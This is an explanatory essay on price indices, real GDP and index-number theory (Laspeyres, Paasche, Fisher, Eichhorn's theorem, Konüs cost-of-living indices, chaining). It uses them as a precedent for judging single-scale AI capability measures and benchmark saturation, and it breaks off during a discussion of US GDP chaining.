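# Price Indices and GDP as Precedents for a Single Measure of AI Capability

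## What problem does an index number solve?

An index number states how an aggregate in one situation compares with the same aggregate in another, usually as a ratio. An aggregate is one number that summarises many unlike quantities, such as the general level of prices or the total output of a country. The best-known index numbers come from national statistical offices and include the consumer price index, which newspapers use to report inflation, and the series for real gross domestic product (GDP), which they use to report economic growth. Neither the price level nor total output has a natural unit like the single animal in a herd of cattle. Economists still use both aggregates, and people have been working out how to build index numbers since at least 1707.

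AI researchers have recently begun to build a similar measure, a single scale of capability that can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if nobody ran both on the same tests. Critics object that such a scale has no natural unit. Its defenders can point out that economists use measures that lack one too. The strength of that defence depends on what justifies the economists' measures.

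### Adding bread to phones

Suppose a country produces 100 tonnes of bread and 10 phones. Adding the two gives 110, or 100,010 if the bread is weighed in kilograms, and neither total means anything. A shared unit would not help much. *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, a United Nations chapter for the 2025 revision of the international rules on national accounts, points out that the sum of 10 tonnes of coal and 20 tonnes of sugar has no economic meaning. It also notes that even adding 10 cars of one type to 20 of another gives no useful total if the types differ in quality. Averaging prices has a similar problem, because the price of a tonne of bread is a thousand times the price of a kilogram, so an average of bread and phone prices depends on the unit used for bread.

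Using money values avoids this problem. The value of a good is its price multiplied by its quantity, v = p × q. Going from tonnes to kilograms multiplies q by a thousand and divides p by a thousand, so v doesn't change. Because every value is in the same currency, values can be added. The United Nations treats the total as meaningful because, in a market, relative prices should reflect both what goods cost to produce and how useful buyers find them. Much of the justification for what follows depends on prices actually doing so.

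A sum of values mixes prices and quantities, so spending can rise because people buy more or because they pay more. A price index measures how much prices changed overall between two periods, and a quantity index (national accountants usually say "volume index") does the same for quantities. The two multiplied together should give the change in value. If prices rise by 5% and quantities by 8%, value rises by 13.4%, because 1.05 × 1.08 = 1.134. Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, list this requirement as the product test. A statistician who knows the change in value and has a price index can divide the first by the second to get the quantity index, without constructing it separately. A price index used this way is called a deflator. Values measured in the prices of their own period are nominal, and dividing them by a deflator gives real values,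 which exclude the change in prices.

The consumer price index, or CPI, tracks the prices that households pay. In its simplest form it compares the cost of one fixed basket of goods at two dates. *The Early History of Price Index Research* (Diewert, 1988) traces this method to William Fleetwood, an English bishop who wanted to compare the value of money for an Oxford student in 1460 and in 1707. He priced five quarters of wheat, four hogsheads of beer and six yards of cloth at both dates. In 1780 the Massachusetts legislature tied its soldiers' pay to the price of a basket of corn, beef, wool and sole leather, after inflation had reduced the value of their fixed wages. Joseph Lowe worked the idea out in detail in 1823. He proposed a basket that the government would revise every five years, and hoped that wages, rents and even government bonds would be tied to its price. The theory volume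 of the IMF's *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025), backed by six international bodies including the World Bank and Eurostat, now covers the subject in 433 pages.

GDP is the money value of what a country produces in a quarter or a year, minus the goods and services used up in production, so that the flour in bread is not counted twice. Real GDP is the same total adjusted for price changes. *System of National Accounts 2025 full chapters* (2024) acknowledges that the size of GDP depends on which activities are defined as production. It also notes that GDP has become a common indicator of how well a country's people live, although the statisticians who compile it routinely warn against that use.

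### One economy, two inflation rates

An example economy has two goods, bread (good A, measured in kilograms) and phones (good B). The price of phones is unrealistically low to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Earlier price | Earlier quantity | Earlier spending | Later price | Later quantity | Later spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good A (bread) | 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 80 | 160 |
| Good B (phones) | 10 | 10 | 100 | 5 | 40 | 200 |
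| Total | | | 200 | | | 360 |

If nominal spending has risen by 80%, a statistician can find out how much of that is inflation by following Fleetwood and comparing the cost of a fixed basket of goods at the start and end of the period. The statistician must first choose which basket to use.

The earlier basket, 100 kilograms and 10 phones, cost 200 at the earlier prices and costs 100 × 2 + 10 × 5 = 250 at the later ones, so by this measure prices rose by 25%. This is the Laspeyres index, Σp₁q₀ / Σp₀q₀, which Étienne Laspeyres proposed in 1871. The subscript 0 marks the earlier period and 1 the later. The later basket, 80 kilograms and 40 phones, costs 360 at the later prices and would have cost 80 × 1 + 40 × 10 = 480 at the earlier ones, so by this measure prices fell by 25%. This is the Paasche index, Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₁, from 1874.

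The two price indices therefore give different estimates of real output growth. Dividing the 1.80-fold change in value by the Laspeyres price index gives 1.44, or growth of 44%, while dividing it by the Paasche price index gives 2.40, or growth of 140%.

Both indices are calculated correctly, but they give different weights to each component. In the earlier period households split their spending evenly, so a doubling of the bread price and a halving of the phone price average out at (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25. In the later basket, phones make up 400 of the 480 total at the earlier prices, so the fall in the phone price outweighs the rise in the bread price. Laspeyres is usually above Paasche, as it is here, because buyers move towards whatever has become cheaper. Firms that set their own prices and shift output towards goods that have become more expensive have the opposite effect. In real economies,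 one price seldom halves while another doubles between two readings, so the gap is normally much smaller than in this example, but statisticians still have to choose a basket.

Theory doesn't settle the choice of basket either. The United Nations drafters find no reason to prefer either basket when the aim is only to compare two periods, and Diewert and Shimizu call the two formulas "equally plausible". The usual compromise is the Fisher index, the geometric mean of the two.

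Diewert and Shimizu cite a 1978 proof by Wolfgang Eichhorn that, with two or more goods, no pair of formulas can compute a price level from each period's prices alone and a quantity level from its quantities alone, such that the two always multiply to total spending. With such formulas, we could measure inflation by dividing one period's price level by another's, without choosing a basket. The bread and phones example shows why they can't exist. Let P₀ and P₁ be the price levels in the two periods, and Q₀ and Q₁ the quantity levels. Total spending gives P₀Q₀ = 200 and P₁Q₁ = 360. The formulas must also work when we combine one period's basket with the other period's prices, so P₁Q₀ = 250 and P₀Q₁ = 480. Multiplying the first two equations gives P₀P₁Q₀Q₁ = 72,000, but multiplying the other two gives 120,000 for the same product, which is a contradiction. A price index therefore has to compare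 two periods, using the prices and quantities of both.

### What kind of scale

Doubts about a unit are often doubts about which statements its numbers can support. On an ordinal scale, only order carries meaning. Finishing places in a race show that first beat second and second beat third, but not by how much, and any other labels that keep the order would work as well. On an interval scale, differences also carry meaning. Going from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as going from 30 to 40, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention. A ratio scale, such as those used for Kelvin temperatures, weights and sprint times, has a true zero, so ratios carry meaning too and only the size of the unit is left to choose.

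Gregory Lewis, in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), uses these distinctions to criticize measures of AI, and gives the example of an exam. If one pupil gets six questions out of ten right and another gets four, the first has 50% more correct answers, because correct answers are on a ratio scale. But it would be absurd to conclude that the first pupil is 50% better at mathematics. The pupil with the higher score is probably better at mathematics, but the ratio between the scores does not carry over to ability.

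A claim such as "prices rose by 25%" treats a price index as a ratio scale. In the bread-and-phones economy, however, one index shows prices rising and the other does not, so the two do not even rank the periods' price levels the same way. Both quantity indices show that output grew, and they differ only in how much. An aggregate can therefore answer one question reliably but not another, even from the same data.

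### Why AI benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI models, usually by the share they get right. FrontierMath has about 300 mathematics problems that are hard for people. MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam covering school, university and professional subjects.

A benchmark's questions stay the same while models improve, so the best models eventually all score near the top. The benchmark then no longer separates them, which researchers call saturation. MMLU is already saturated. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) records that several frontier models have passed 90%, and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no MMLU score. Developers may drop a test for other reasons, such as cost or marketing, so a missing score is only weak evidence of saturation.

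*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence from a survey of 60 language benchmarks. It counts a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score observed. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the standard error of that gap. A value near 1 means the gap is too small to distinguish from noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or above, which the paper classes as high or very high saturation. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the test questions secret made no visible difference, though only four benchmarks in the sample kept theirs secret.

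The count of 29 is less certain than it looks because it depends on how the index treats test size. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root. Take a test with 10,000 questions on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%. With the square root, the standard error of the gap is about 4 points and the index is 0.78, which counts as high saturation. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.4 points and the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions across their whole sample, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation class. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore fairly reliable, but the number classed as saturated is much less so.

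Once the leading models all score near the top of a benchmark, it is little help in tracking further progress, even if the scores mean that the models have mastered the skill it tests. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts the useful life of a typical benchmark at one to three years, so no single benchmark covers the whole period from the early chatbots to current models. Switching to harder tests makes scores from before and after the change incomparable. The blogger datamager noticed that the top score on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, was 69 in August 2025 but 61 in 2026, although models had improved and the frontier had moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. The score was lower because the firm had needed to add harder benchmarks to the average.

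This is why people want a single scale that outlasts the individual benchmarks in it. A stitched scale compares models that were tested on different benchmarks by using the overlap in models and benchmarks to link their results. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its builders want it to do more than rank models. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) proposes using the underlying method to detect sudden accelerations in capability, which requires the size of the differences between scores to be meaningful.

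### The argument from precedent

Lizka Vaintrob argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026) that most benchmark scores lack natural units, so the slopes and bends people find when they plot those scores over time don't measure anything real. A benchmark's designer chooses the tasks and can stretch part of the scale by adding more tasks of that difficulty. Vaintrob still accepts such scores for rough rankings and milestones.

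One can argue from economics that the lack of a natural unit does not by itself discredit a single measure of AI capability. The price level and real GDP have no natural unit either, and economists put them to good use.

If the argument is sound, it answers only one objection, and a particular scale may still be bad for other reasons. The argument also assumes that a measure of AI capability shares the features that make the economic numbers useful. It clearly shares some of them. For example, an arbitrary starting point is acceptable in both fields. Statisticians set a price index to 100 in a year of their choosing, so a reading of 130 is informative only when compared with the reading for another year. Epoch AI likewise describes absolute values on its index as "meaningless by themselves".

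The Laspeyres and Paasche indices use different baskets, but both take their weights from what buyers actually paid, and the quantities they combine, such as kilograms and phones, are already on ratio scales. No market sets a price for a correct answer on FrontierMath in terms of correct answers on MMLU. In Marginal Revolution's *A consumption basket approach to measuring AI progress* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen proposes weighting AI tasks by how people use the models, ideally by what they would pay for each use. Cowen expects that a basket of everyday requests (legal questions, travel plans, recipes) would show enormous progress since 2022 but much slower progress to come, because many of the answers are already about as good as they can get. Cowen also expects the disagreement between baskets to recur, since weights from today's uses and weights from uses five years from now could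 give different rates of progress for the same models.

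## How can an aggregate be defined without a natural unit?

Eichhorn's theorem rules out separate price and quantity levels that always multiply to total spending. The bread-and-phones figures illustrated this for one economy. The general proof helps economists see which requirements they must relax to define an aggregate.

### Eichhorn's proof

Diewert (2020), in *The Axiomatic or Test Approach to Index Number Theory*, gives the proof in a few lines. The price level is c(p) and the quantity level is f(q). Both must be positive, and their product must equal total spending, Σpᵢqᵢ, for every combination of positive prices and quantities.

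Suppose every price is 1. The price level is then some fixed number, a, and total spending is the sum of the quantities, so f(q) = Σqᵢ / a. Now suppose every quantity is 1. The quantity level is then some fixed number, b, and total spending is the sum of the prices, so c(p) = Σpᵢ / b. These are the only possible formulas, and they fail because their product, (Σpᵢ)(Σqᵢ) / ab, multiplies every price by every quantity, including the price of bread by the number of phones. With two goods, ab has to be 2, because total spending is 2 when all prices and quantities are 1. In the earlier period of the example, the prices sum to 11 and the quantities to 110, so the formulas give spending of 11 × 110 / 2 = 605, but households actually spent 200.

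The only quantity level left at the last step is 110, the sum of 100 kilograms and 10 phones, which is the meaningless total that index numbers were supposed to replace.

The theorem assumes that the price level depends only on prices and the quantity level only on quantities. It also assumes that the formulas must hold for every combination of prices and quantities, including combinations that no market would produce. Most index-number theory drops the first assumption, while the economic approach, described later in this section, drops the second.

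### From levels to ratios

A statistician can still compare the two periods without separate levels. The price index is then a function of the prices and quantities in both periods, P(p₀, p₁, q₀, q₁), and the product test determines the matching quantity index. The Laspeyres and Paasche indices both have this form.

Diewert (2026) points out in *On the Theory and Practice of Proper Indexes* that a comparison of two periods never fixes the absolute level of either prices or quantities, so levels can be calculated only after someone chooses one of them. With the Laspeyres price index of 1.25, setting the earlier price level to 1 gives quantity levels of 200 and 288, while setting the earlier quantity level to 1 gives 1 and 1.44. Quantity grows by 44% in both cases.

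This removes the need for a natural unit, but economists still have to choose which function to use. They have four approaches to choosing one, based on fixed baskets, statistical averages, lists of desirable properties, and a theory of what buyers want.

### Averaging the baskets

The fixed-basket approach leads to the Laspeyres and Paasche indices, and then to some average of the two. The Fisher index uses their geometric mean, √(1.25 × 0.75) = 0.968, so on this measure prices fell by 3.2%. The arithmetic mean would be easier to explain to the public, but it gives 1.00, or no change in prices.

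The geometric mean is preferable because it passes the time reversal test. If prices rise by a quarter between two dates, a comparison run backwards from the later date should show them falling by a fifth, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The Laspeyres index fails this test. Going backwards, its starting basket is the later one, which costs 360 at the later prices and 480 at the earlier ones, so the backward index is 1.333. Multiplying the forward and backward indices gives 1.25 × 1.333 = 1.67, a 67% rise even though prices have returned to their starting level. The arithmetic mean of Laspeyres and Paasche comes closer but also fails, with 1.00 forwards and 1.067 backwards. The Fisher index, their geometric mean, gives 0.968 and 1.033, which multiply to 1. According to Diewert and Shimizu, the geometric mean is the only average that passes among those that treat the two indices alike and double when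 both indices double.

The Dutch economist Nicolaas Pierson, who came up with the test in 1896, was so upset by how many common formulas failed it that he proposed abandoning index numbers altogether.

Another option is to average the baskets instead of the indices. The Walsh index prices a single basket containing the geometric mean of each good's two quantities, here about 89.4 kilograms and 20 phones. It comes to 0.964.

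### Treating price changes as noisy readings

In the nineteenth century, William Stanley Jevons and Francis Edgeworth treated index numbers as a problem in statistics. In this stochastic approach, each good's price ratio is a noisy measurement of one common inflation rate, much as repeated weighings are noisy measurements of one weight. The obvious way to estimate the inflation rate is therefore to average the price ratios.

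The choice of average changes the result. If bread doubles in price and phones halve, the arithmetic mean of the price ratios, known as the Carli index, is (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25. Measured backwards in time, the ratios are 0.5 and 2 and the mean is again 1.25, so the index shows prices rising by a quarter in both directions. Jevons used the geometric mean, which is 1 in both directions and so passes the time reversal test. But the Jevons index still counts every good equally, however little of it people buy.

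The econometrician Henri Theil dealt with the weighting in 1967. Imagine drawing one price ratio at random, in such a way that every dollar of spending has the same chance of selecting the good it was spent on. The average result depends on whether the dollars come from the earlier or the later period, so Theil averaged the two sets of spending shares. The result is the Törnqvist index:

ln P = Σ ½(s₀ + s₁) ln(p₁ / p₀)

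Here s₀ and s₁ are a good's shares of spending in the two periods. Bread's share was 50% in the first period and 44.4% in the second, and phones made up the rest, so the index is 0.962.

The comparison with repeated weighings is the weakest part of this approach. Weighing errors are random, but the price of phones may have halved because factories found a cheaper way to make them. The two ratios may therefore not share a common inflation rate that an average could recover. Without that assumption, the Törnqvist formula is still a sensible summary of the price changes, but we need another explanation of what it summarises.

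### Tests that an index should pass

The axiomatic approach starts with a list of properties that a price index should have and looks for formulas that have all of them. For example, the index should double if every later price doubles, and it should lie between the smallest and largest of the individual price ratios. Most of the properties hold automatically when there is only one good and the index is just p₁ / p₀.

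The commensurability test, which bears most directly on the worry about units, requires an index to stay the same when the unit of any good changes, say from kilograms to pounds. A formula that compares the sums of the prices fails. With bread priced per kilogram, the sum falls 36%, from 11 to 7. With bread priced per pound, it falls 43%, and with bread priced per tonne, it nearly doubles, from 1,010 to 2,005. The Laspeyres index passes because it multiplies every price by a quantity, and the product is the same in any unit.

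An index that passes this test can measure each good in its own unit, so bread and phones don't need a common one. People don't have to agree on which unit to use for each good. However, each unit must have a true zero, because the test only covers changes of unit that multiply a quantity by a constant.

Paul Samuelson and Subramanian Swamy objected in 1974 that the test, properly stated, rules nothing out. Diewert and Shimizu illustrate this with an index that prices a constant annual basket. If a statistician starts recording bread prices per pound but leaves the basket in kilograms, the index changes and appears to fail. If the statistician also converts the basket to pounds, as any competent one would, the index passes. The test is therefore more useful for catching careless formulas than for choosing between careful ones.

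### The proof that singles out the Fisher index

Diewert's survey of the axiomatic approach lists twenty tests and shows that only the Fisher index passes them all. Four of the twenty are enough to prove that no other formula can. One is positivity, which says that the index is always above zero, and another is time reversal. The remaining two concern what happens when someone swaps only half of the data:

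- The quantity reversal test requires the price index to stay the same when the two lists of quantities change places.
- The price reversal test requires the quantity index to stay the same when the two lists of prices change places.

Under both, the weights should treat the two periods symmetrically. P is the price index, and P\* is its value when the two periods' prices are swapped but their quantities are not.

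By the product test, the quantity index is the change in spending divided by the price index. With the real prices, spending goes from 200 to 360. With the prices swapped, households would buy the earlier basket at the later prices, for 250, and the later basket at the earlier prices, for 480. The price reversal test makes the two quantity indices equal:

(360 / 200) / P = (480 / 250) / P\*

The quantity reversal test says that swapping the quantities as well does not alter P\*. But once both the prices and the quantities have changed places, the comparison is simply the original one run backwards, and the time reversal test makes that 1 / P. So P\* = 1 / P, and the equation becomes:

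P² = (360 / 200) × (250 / 480) = 0.9375

Because the index must be positive, P = 0.968. In symbols, the same steps give P² = (Σp₁q₀ / Σp₀q₀) × (Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₁), which is the product of the Laspeyres and Paasche price indices. The matching quantity index is 1.80 / 0.968 = 1.859, so output grew by 86% on this measure, between the earlier estimates of 44% and 140%.

The other formulas do less well on the list of twenty.

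| Index | Price index in the example | Tests failed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 1.250 | 3 |
| Paasche | 0.750 | 3 |
| Walsh | 0.964 | 4 |
| Törnqvist | 0.962 | 9 |
| Fisher | 0.968 | 0 |

The number of failed tests is a poor guide to an index's quality, because the tests are not equally important. The Laspeyres and Paasche indices fail only the three reversal tests, but Diewert regards failing time reversal as a severe limitation. The ranking also depends on the choice of axioms, and the Törnqvist index is best under a different set that treats the index as a weighted average of price ratios. The Fisher index fails the circularity test, which concerns comparisons across three or more periods and is not among the twenty tests.

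Diewert describes two of the proof's premises, the quantity and price reversal tests, as controversial. They treat prices and quantities as independent, whereas economists usually assume that what people buy depends on what it costs. Replacing the price reversal test with the factor reversal test still yields the Fisher index. The factor reversal test requires the same formula for both indices, so that swapping prices and quantities in the price index gives the matching quantity index. Samuelson and Swamy agreed that the two indices should match, but saw no reason why they should share a formula.

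### One formula for every purpose?

Irving Fisher, the Yale economist for whom the index is named, believed he had found the right formula for all uses. Cruz e Silva and Almeida, in *The Making of Index Numbers in the Early 1920s*, describe how he presented it to the American Statistical Association in December 1920 and then expanded the talk into a 526-page book. In it, he applied 134 formulas to the prices of 36 commodities between 1913 and 1918. Fisher saw his reversal tests as tests of fairness, since the answer shouldn't depend on which date or factor comes first. He rejected most of the formulas as biased or erratic, found that thirteen of the rest passed both the time and factor reversal tests, and chose among those for accuracy and simplicity.

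Most of the other leading figures in the debate had little against Fisher's formula, but they disagreed with him that one formula could suit every purpose. Wesley Mitchell of Columbia University wanted to choose a method for each use of index numbers. Fisher replied that a formula is a statistical mechanism like a correlation coefficient, and that nobody changes the way they calculate a correlation to suit the subject, though in 1902 he had criticised the economist Correa Walsh for ignoring the purpose of an index. The British statistician Udny Yule added in 1923 that Fisher had judged accuracy by how closely his thirteen formulas agreed with one another, even though all of them might be wrong for a particular purpose.

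Mitchell's objection still applies after the uniqueness proof, which shows what follows from the tests but cannot show that they suit a given use. Suppose a union wants its members to be able to keep buying the same basket of goods, which used to cost 200. The basket now costs 250, so they need a 25% raise, which is the Laspeyres figure. A contract tied to the Fisher index would cut their pay from 200 to 194. Whether that would be unfair depends on whether members care about the old basket itself or only about living as well as they did when they bought it, and the tests do not address that.

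### What prices reveal

The economic approach does address it, and also explains why spending should supply the weights. At the earlier prices, one phone costs as much as 10 kilograms of bread. A household that would rather have another phone than another 10 kilograms of bread gains by buying more phones and less bread, until one more phone is worth exactly 10 kilograms of bread to it. At the later prices, a phone costs only as much as 2.5 kilograms of bread, so the household buys more phones until an extra one is worth no more than that to it.

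*The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) presents Wold's identity, under which the ratio of two goods' prices equals the ratio of their marginal utilities. A good's marginal utility is the gain from one more unit of it, as measured by a utility function, a formula that gives a higher number to baskets the household prefers. Prices therefore act as exchange rates between unlike goods, and how households compare bread with phones can be inferred from their purchases without asking them.

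The exchange rate holds only at the margin. A household with ten phones may trade one for 10 kilograms of bread but refuse any amount of bread for its last phone.

### The cost of one standard of living

In 1924 the Russian economist A. A. Konüs used this idea to define what a price index should measure. His cost-of-living index is the lowest cost of reaching a given standard of living at the later prices, divided by the lowest cost at the earlier prices. If C(u, p) is the lowest cost of reaching standard u at prices p, the index is C(u, p₁) / C(u, p₀). The basket of goods can change between the two dates, as long as it provides the same standard of living.

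Nobody can observe C directly, but Konüs showed that ordinary data put limits on it. Households spent 200 to reach their standard of living in the earlier period. At the later prices, the same basket would cost 250, but another basket might provide the same standard for less. The index for that standard is therefore at most 250 / 200 = 1.25, the Laspeyres index. In the later period, households spent 360 to reach their new standard. At the earlier prices, the later basket would have cost 480, but another basket might have provided that standard for less. The index for the later standard is therefore at least 360 / 480 = 0.75, the Paasche index. In each case, the gap between the true index and the observed one arises because the observed index ignores households' ability to substitute one good for another.

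Each limit bounds the true index from one side only, and the two limits apply to different standards of living. Konüs also proved that for some standard in between, the true index lies between Laspeyres and Paasche. When the two indices are close, any reasonable average of them is a good estimate. In the example they are 50 percentage points apart, so the limits alone don't show whether the cost of living rose or fell.

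### Recovering the index from observed data

To narrow the range, economists make an assumption about the form of the utility function. Suppose a household ranks baskets of B kilograms of bread and H phones by

f = √(0.1B² + 38BH + 10H²)

With 100 kilograms of bread and 10 phones, one more phone is worth 10 kilograms of bread to this household, which matches the earlier prices. With 80 kilograms and 40 phones, it is worth 2.5 kilograms, which matches the later prices. The household would therefore choose the two baskets in the example. Its utility is 200 in the earlier period and 371.8 in the later one, a ratio of 1.859, which equals the Fisher quantity index.

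The Fisher index matches the ratio of utilities for any household whose utility is the square root of a quadratic like this one. Marginal utilities then have a simple form, which makes the Laspeyres quantity index equal K / f(q₀)² and the Paasche quantity index equal f(q₁)² / K, where K combines the two baskets and is 96,000 here. The Fisher index is the square root of the product of the two, so K cancels, leaving f(q₁) / f(q₀). A statistician can calculate that ratio from prices and quantities without knowing the numbers 0.1, 38 and 10.

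An index formula is exact for a utility function when it reproduces the true ratio in this way. Konüs and Sergei Byushgens noticed in 1926 that the Fisher formula has this property. In 1976 Diewert called a formula superlative if it is exact for a family of functions flexible enough to approximate any smooth preferences near a given basket. The approximation has to match both the slopes and the curvature of the utility function, because the curvature determines how far buyers switch when prices change. The Fisher index is superlative, and it can handle both perfect substitutes and goods that people use only in fixed proportions.

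If the union members have the preferences above, the cheapest way for them to live as well as before is to buy about 43 kilograms of bread and 21.5 phones. That costs 194 at the later prices, which is what a contract tied to the Fisher index would pay them. They would be no worse off, even though they could no longer afford the old basket.

There are infinitely many superlative formulas, including the Walsh and Törnqvist indices. When prices and quantities change only a little, all of them give nearly the same answer. Even in the example, where one price doubles and the other halves, the Walsh, Törnqvist and Fisher indices range only from 0.962 to 0.968. In the chapter on the economic approach, Diewert is somewhat reassured that these three formulas come out best whichever approach one takes, but warns that they can diverge in comparisons between countries or in data for periods shorter than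 a year, where prices and quantities vary more. Yule's point applies here too. The formulas agree because they use the same data in similarly even-handed ways, so their agreement cannot confirm that households behave as the theory assumes.

### Why this does not contradict Eichhorn

In the example, the household's price level and quantity level multiply to its spending. If the earlier price level is set to 1, the price and quantity levels are 1 and 200 in the earlier period, for spending of 200, and 0.968 and 371.8 in the later one, for spending of 360. Eichhorn's theorem seems to imply that such levels cannot exist.

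The earlier contradiction came from the mixed cases, which value one period's basket at the other period's prices. In these cases, the household's price and quantity levels do not multiply to the cost of the basket. The later price level times the earlier quantity level is 194, but the earlier basket costs 250 at later prices. The earlier price level times the later quantity level is 372, but the later basket would have cost 480 at earlier prices. In both cases the product is what a sensible household would pay for the same standard of living, and the basket costs more because no sensible household would buy it at those prices. Diewert's recent paper on proper indexes explains that quantities in the economic approach cannot vary independently of prices. The equation c(p) × f(q) = Σpᵢqᵢ has to hold only for baskets that buyers would choose.

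Getting around the theorem with an index of living standards requires assuming that households choose in a particular way. The fixed-basket and axiomatic approaches make no claims about behaviour, so a Laspeyres index correctly measures the change in a basket's cost even if households shop at random.

### What it means to be 1.859 times as well off

The household's purchases show only which baskets it prefers, so they put its utility on an ordinal scale and can't establish that it is 1.859 times better off. If f describes its preferences, then f² does too, because squaring positive numbers preserves their order. A household that maximised f² would buy exactly the same things at every set of prices, but its utility would have grown by a factor of 3.456 instead of 1.859.

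Economists get ratios out of a household's ranking of baskets by adopting a convention. Money-metric scaling (Samuelson's term) measures a standard of living by what it would cost at some fixed set of prices. Ray scaling measures it in multiples of a reference basket, which lie on a straight line, or ray. Twice the reference basket counts as utility 2, and so does every other basket the household likes equally well. Diewert and Shimizu note that welfare economists tend to recommend ray scaling because it does not depend on prices.

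For the household above, the choice makes no difference. Its later standard of living costs 1.859 times as much as its earlier one at any fixed prices, and it would be just as happy with 1.859 copies of the earlier basket, or about 186 kilograms and 18.6 phones. The number is a ratio of money or of baskets, both of which have a true zero. The household's preferences are used only to find the amount of money or number of baskets that matches its standard of living, so the ratio does not mean that the household is 1.859 times as satisfied.

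The conventions give the same ratio only if preferences are homothetic, which means that at given prices a household with twice the income buys twice as much of everything. Suppose instead that a household needs 100 kilograms of bread and 10 phones for a modest life, and 100 kilograms and 40 phones for a comfortable one, and cannot substitute one good for the other. At the earlier prices the two lives cost 200 and 500, so the comfortable one is 2.5 times as good. At the later prices they cost 250 and 400, so the ratio is 1.6. Measured in multiples of the modest basket, the ratio is 4, because the household needs four modest baskets to get 40 phones. All three methods rank the comfortable life higher, but how many times better it is depends on the convention.

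### How well the assumptions hold

Diewert acknowledges that the evidence contradicts the assumption of homothetic preferences, under which a 1% rise in income raises purchases of everything by 1%. The assumption is more plausible for a narrow group of products, such as different kinds of bread, than for a household's whole budget.

The Törnqvist index can be exact even when preferences are not homothetic. For a flexible family of cost functions, it gives the true cost-of-living index at a standard of living midway between those of the two periods. It can also allow for some changes in taste by averaging indices based on the earlier and later tastes. But the resulting index applies to only one standard of living and may be wrong for others. In the example, the modest life became 25% more expensive (200 to 250), while the comfortable one became 20% cheaper (500 to 400).

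A more basic objection is that people may not have consistent preferences, let alone find the cheapest way of satisfying them. Diewert replies that households do buy more of a product when its price drops sharply, and that the theory only formalises this. But shoppers can respond to price cuts in the right direction and still misjudge what they are buying, in which case the price ratio no longer shows how much one good is worth to them in terms of another. Data can expose some failures, because a household that has homothetic preferences and always minimises its costs can never have a Paasche index above its Laspeyres index. The example meets this condition, with a Paasche index of 0.75 and a Laspeyres index of 1.25, but two observations of two goods are a weak test.

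The timing of purchases is also a problem. People stock up on tinned food during a sale and eat it for months, so their purchases in a given week may be a poor guide to how they live that week. For this reason, Diewert thinks daily cost-of-living indices for individual households may be close to meaningless, and recommends periods of a month or a quarter.

On the production side, the theory assumes that firms take prices as given and minimise costs or maximise revenue. Diewert lists this assumption among the theory's major problems. A firm with market power does not take its prices as given. Diewert also lists separability, which statisticians assume whenever they build an index for one part of the economy. An index of food prices, for instance, assumes that how people trade bread off against rice doesn't depend on what else they own, such as an oven.

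The theory's most demanding assumption is that a whole country can be treated as one buyer, which requires every household to have the same homothetic preferences and face the same prices. Diewert and Shimizu call these requirements "rather strong" and report that many price statisticians reject the economic approach because of them.

In the early 1980s, Robert Pollak proposed an index that does not require households to share preferences. It adds up what it would cost to keep each household at its own standard of living, and divides the total at the later prices by the total at the earlier ones. Laspeyres and Paasche indices for the whole country still provide limits of the kind Konüs found. But adding up costs gives more weight to households that spend more, so economists call the index plutocratic. A democratic index takes the simple average of the households' own indices.

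Suppose the modest and comfortable lives belong to two different households. Together they spent 700 at the earlier prices and would need 650 at the later ones, so the plutocratic index is 0.929 and the cost of living fell by 7%. The democratic index is the average of 1.25 and 0.80, or 1.025, so the cost of living rose by 2.5%. Both indices already use the true cost-of-living index for each household, so a better formula would not remove the difference. They differ because they weight the households differently, and the households' purchases can't determine which weights are right.

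## How are comparisons carried across years when the basket changes?

The index formulas described so far compare two periods, but most published series run for decades. Statisticians build these longer series in two basic ways. A fixed-base index compares every period directly with one base period. A chained index compares each period only with the one before it and multiplies the results, so the change from year 0 to year 3 is P(0→1) × P(1→2) × P(2→3). Each link can use any two-period formula, such as Laspeyres or Fisher.

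Statistical agencies chain their indices mainly because base periods go out of date. *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data* (Fox, Levell and O'Connell, 2025) tracks what a panel of British households bought in supermarkets and similar shops between 2012 and 2019. By the last month, only 32% of spending went on products that the panel had also bought in the first month. With a fixed-base index, statisticians would have to ignore the other 68% or guess what those products would have cost in 2012. With a chained index, they only need products that were on sale in two neighbouring months, although they still need a way to handle new ones.

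Chaining can also make the choice of formula less important, because it tends to narrow the gap between the Laspeyres and Paasche indices when prices and quantities are more similar in neighbouring periods than in distant ones. Balk, Diewert and Nakamura (2010), in *Introduction to Index Number Theory for Price and Productivity Measurement*, report that the 2004 *Consumer Price Index Manual* recommends chaining only when this condition holds.

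### Computers and the growth of US GDP

Until 1996, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, valued every year's output at the prices of one base year. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, used this method to calculate US growth in 1998, valuing the same output at the prices of four different base years. Measured growth was 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices.

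Computers caused most of the trouble. Their prices had fallen sharply, especially after the Bureau began adjusting them for quality in the mid-1980s, and sales had grown just as sharply. At 1970 prices, the computers Americans bought in 1998 would have cost vastly more than buyers actually paid.

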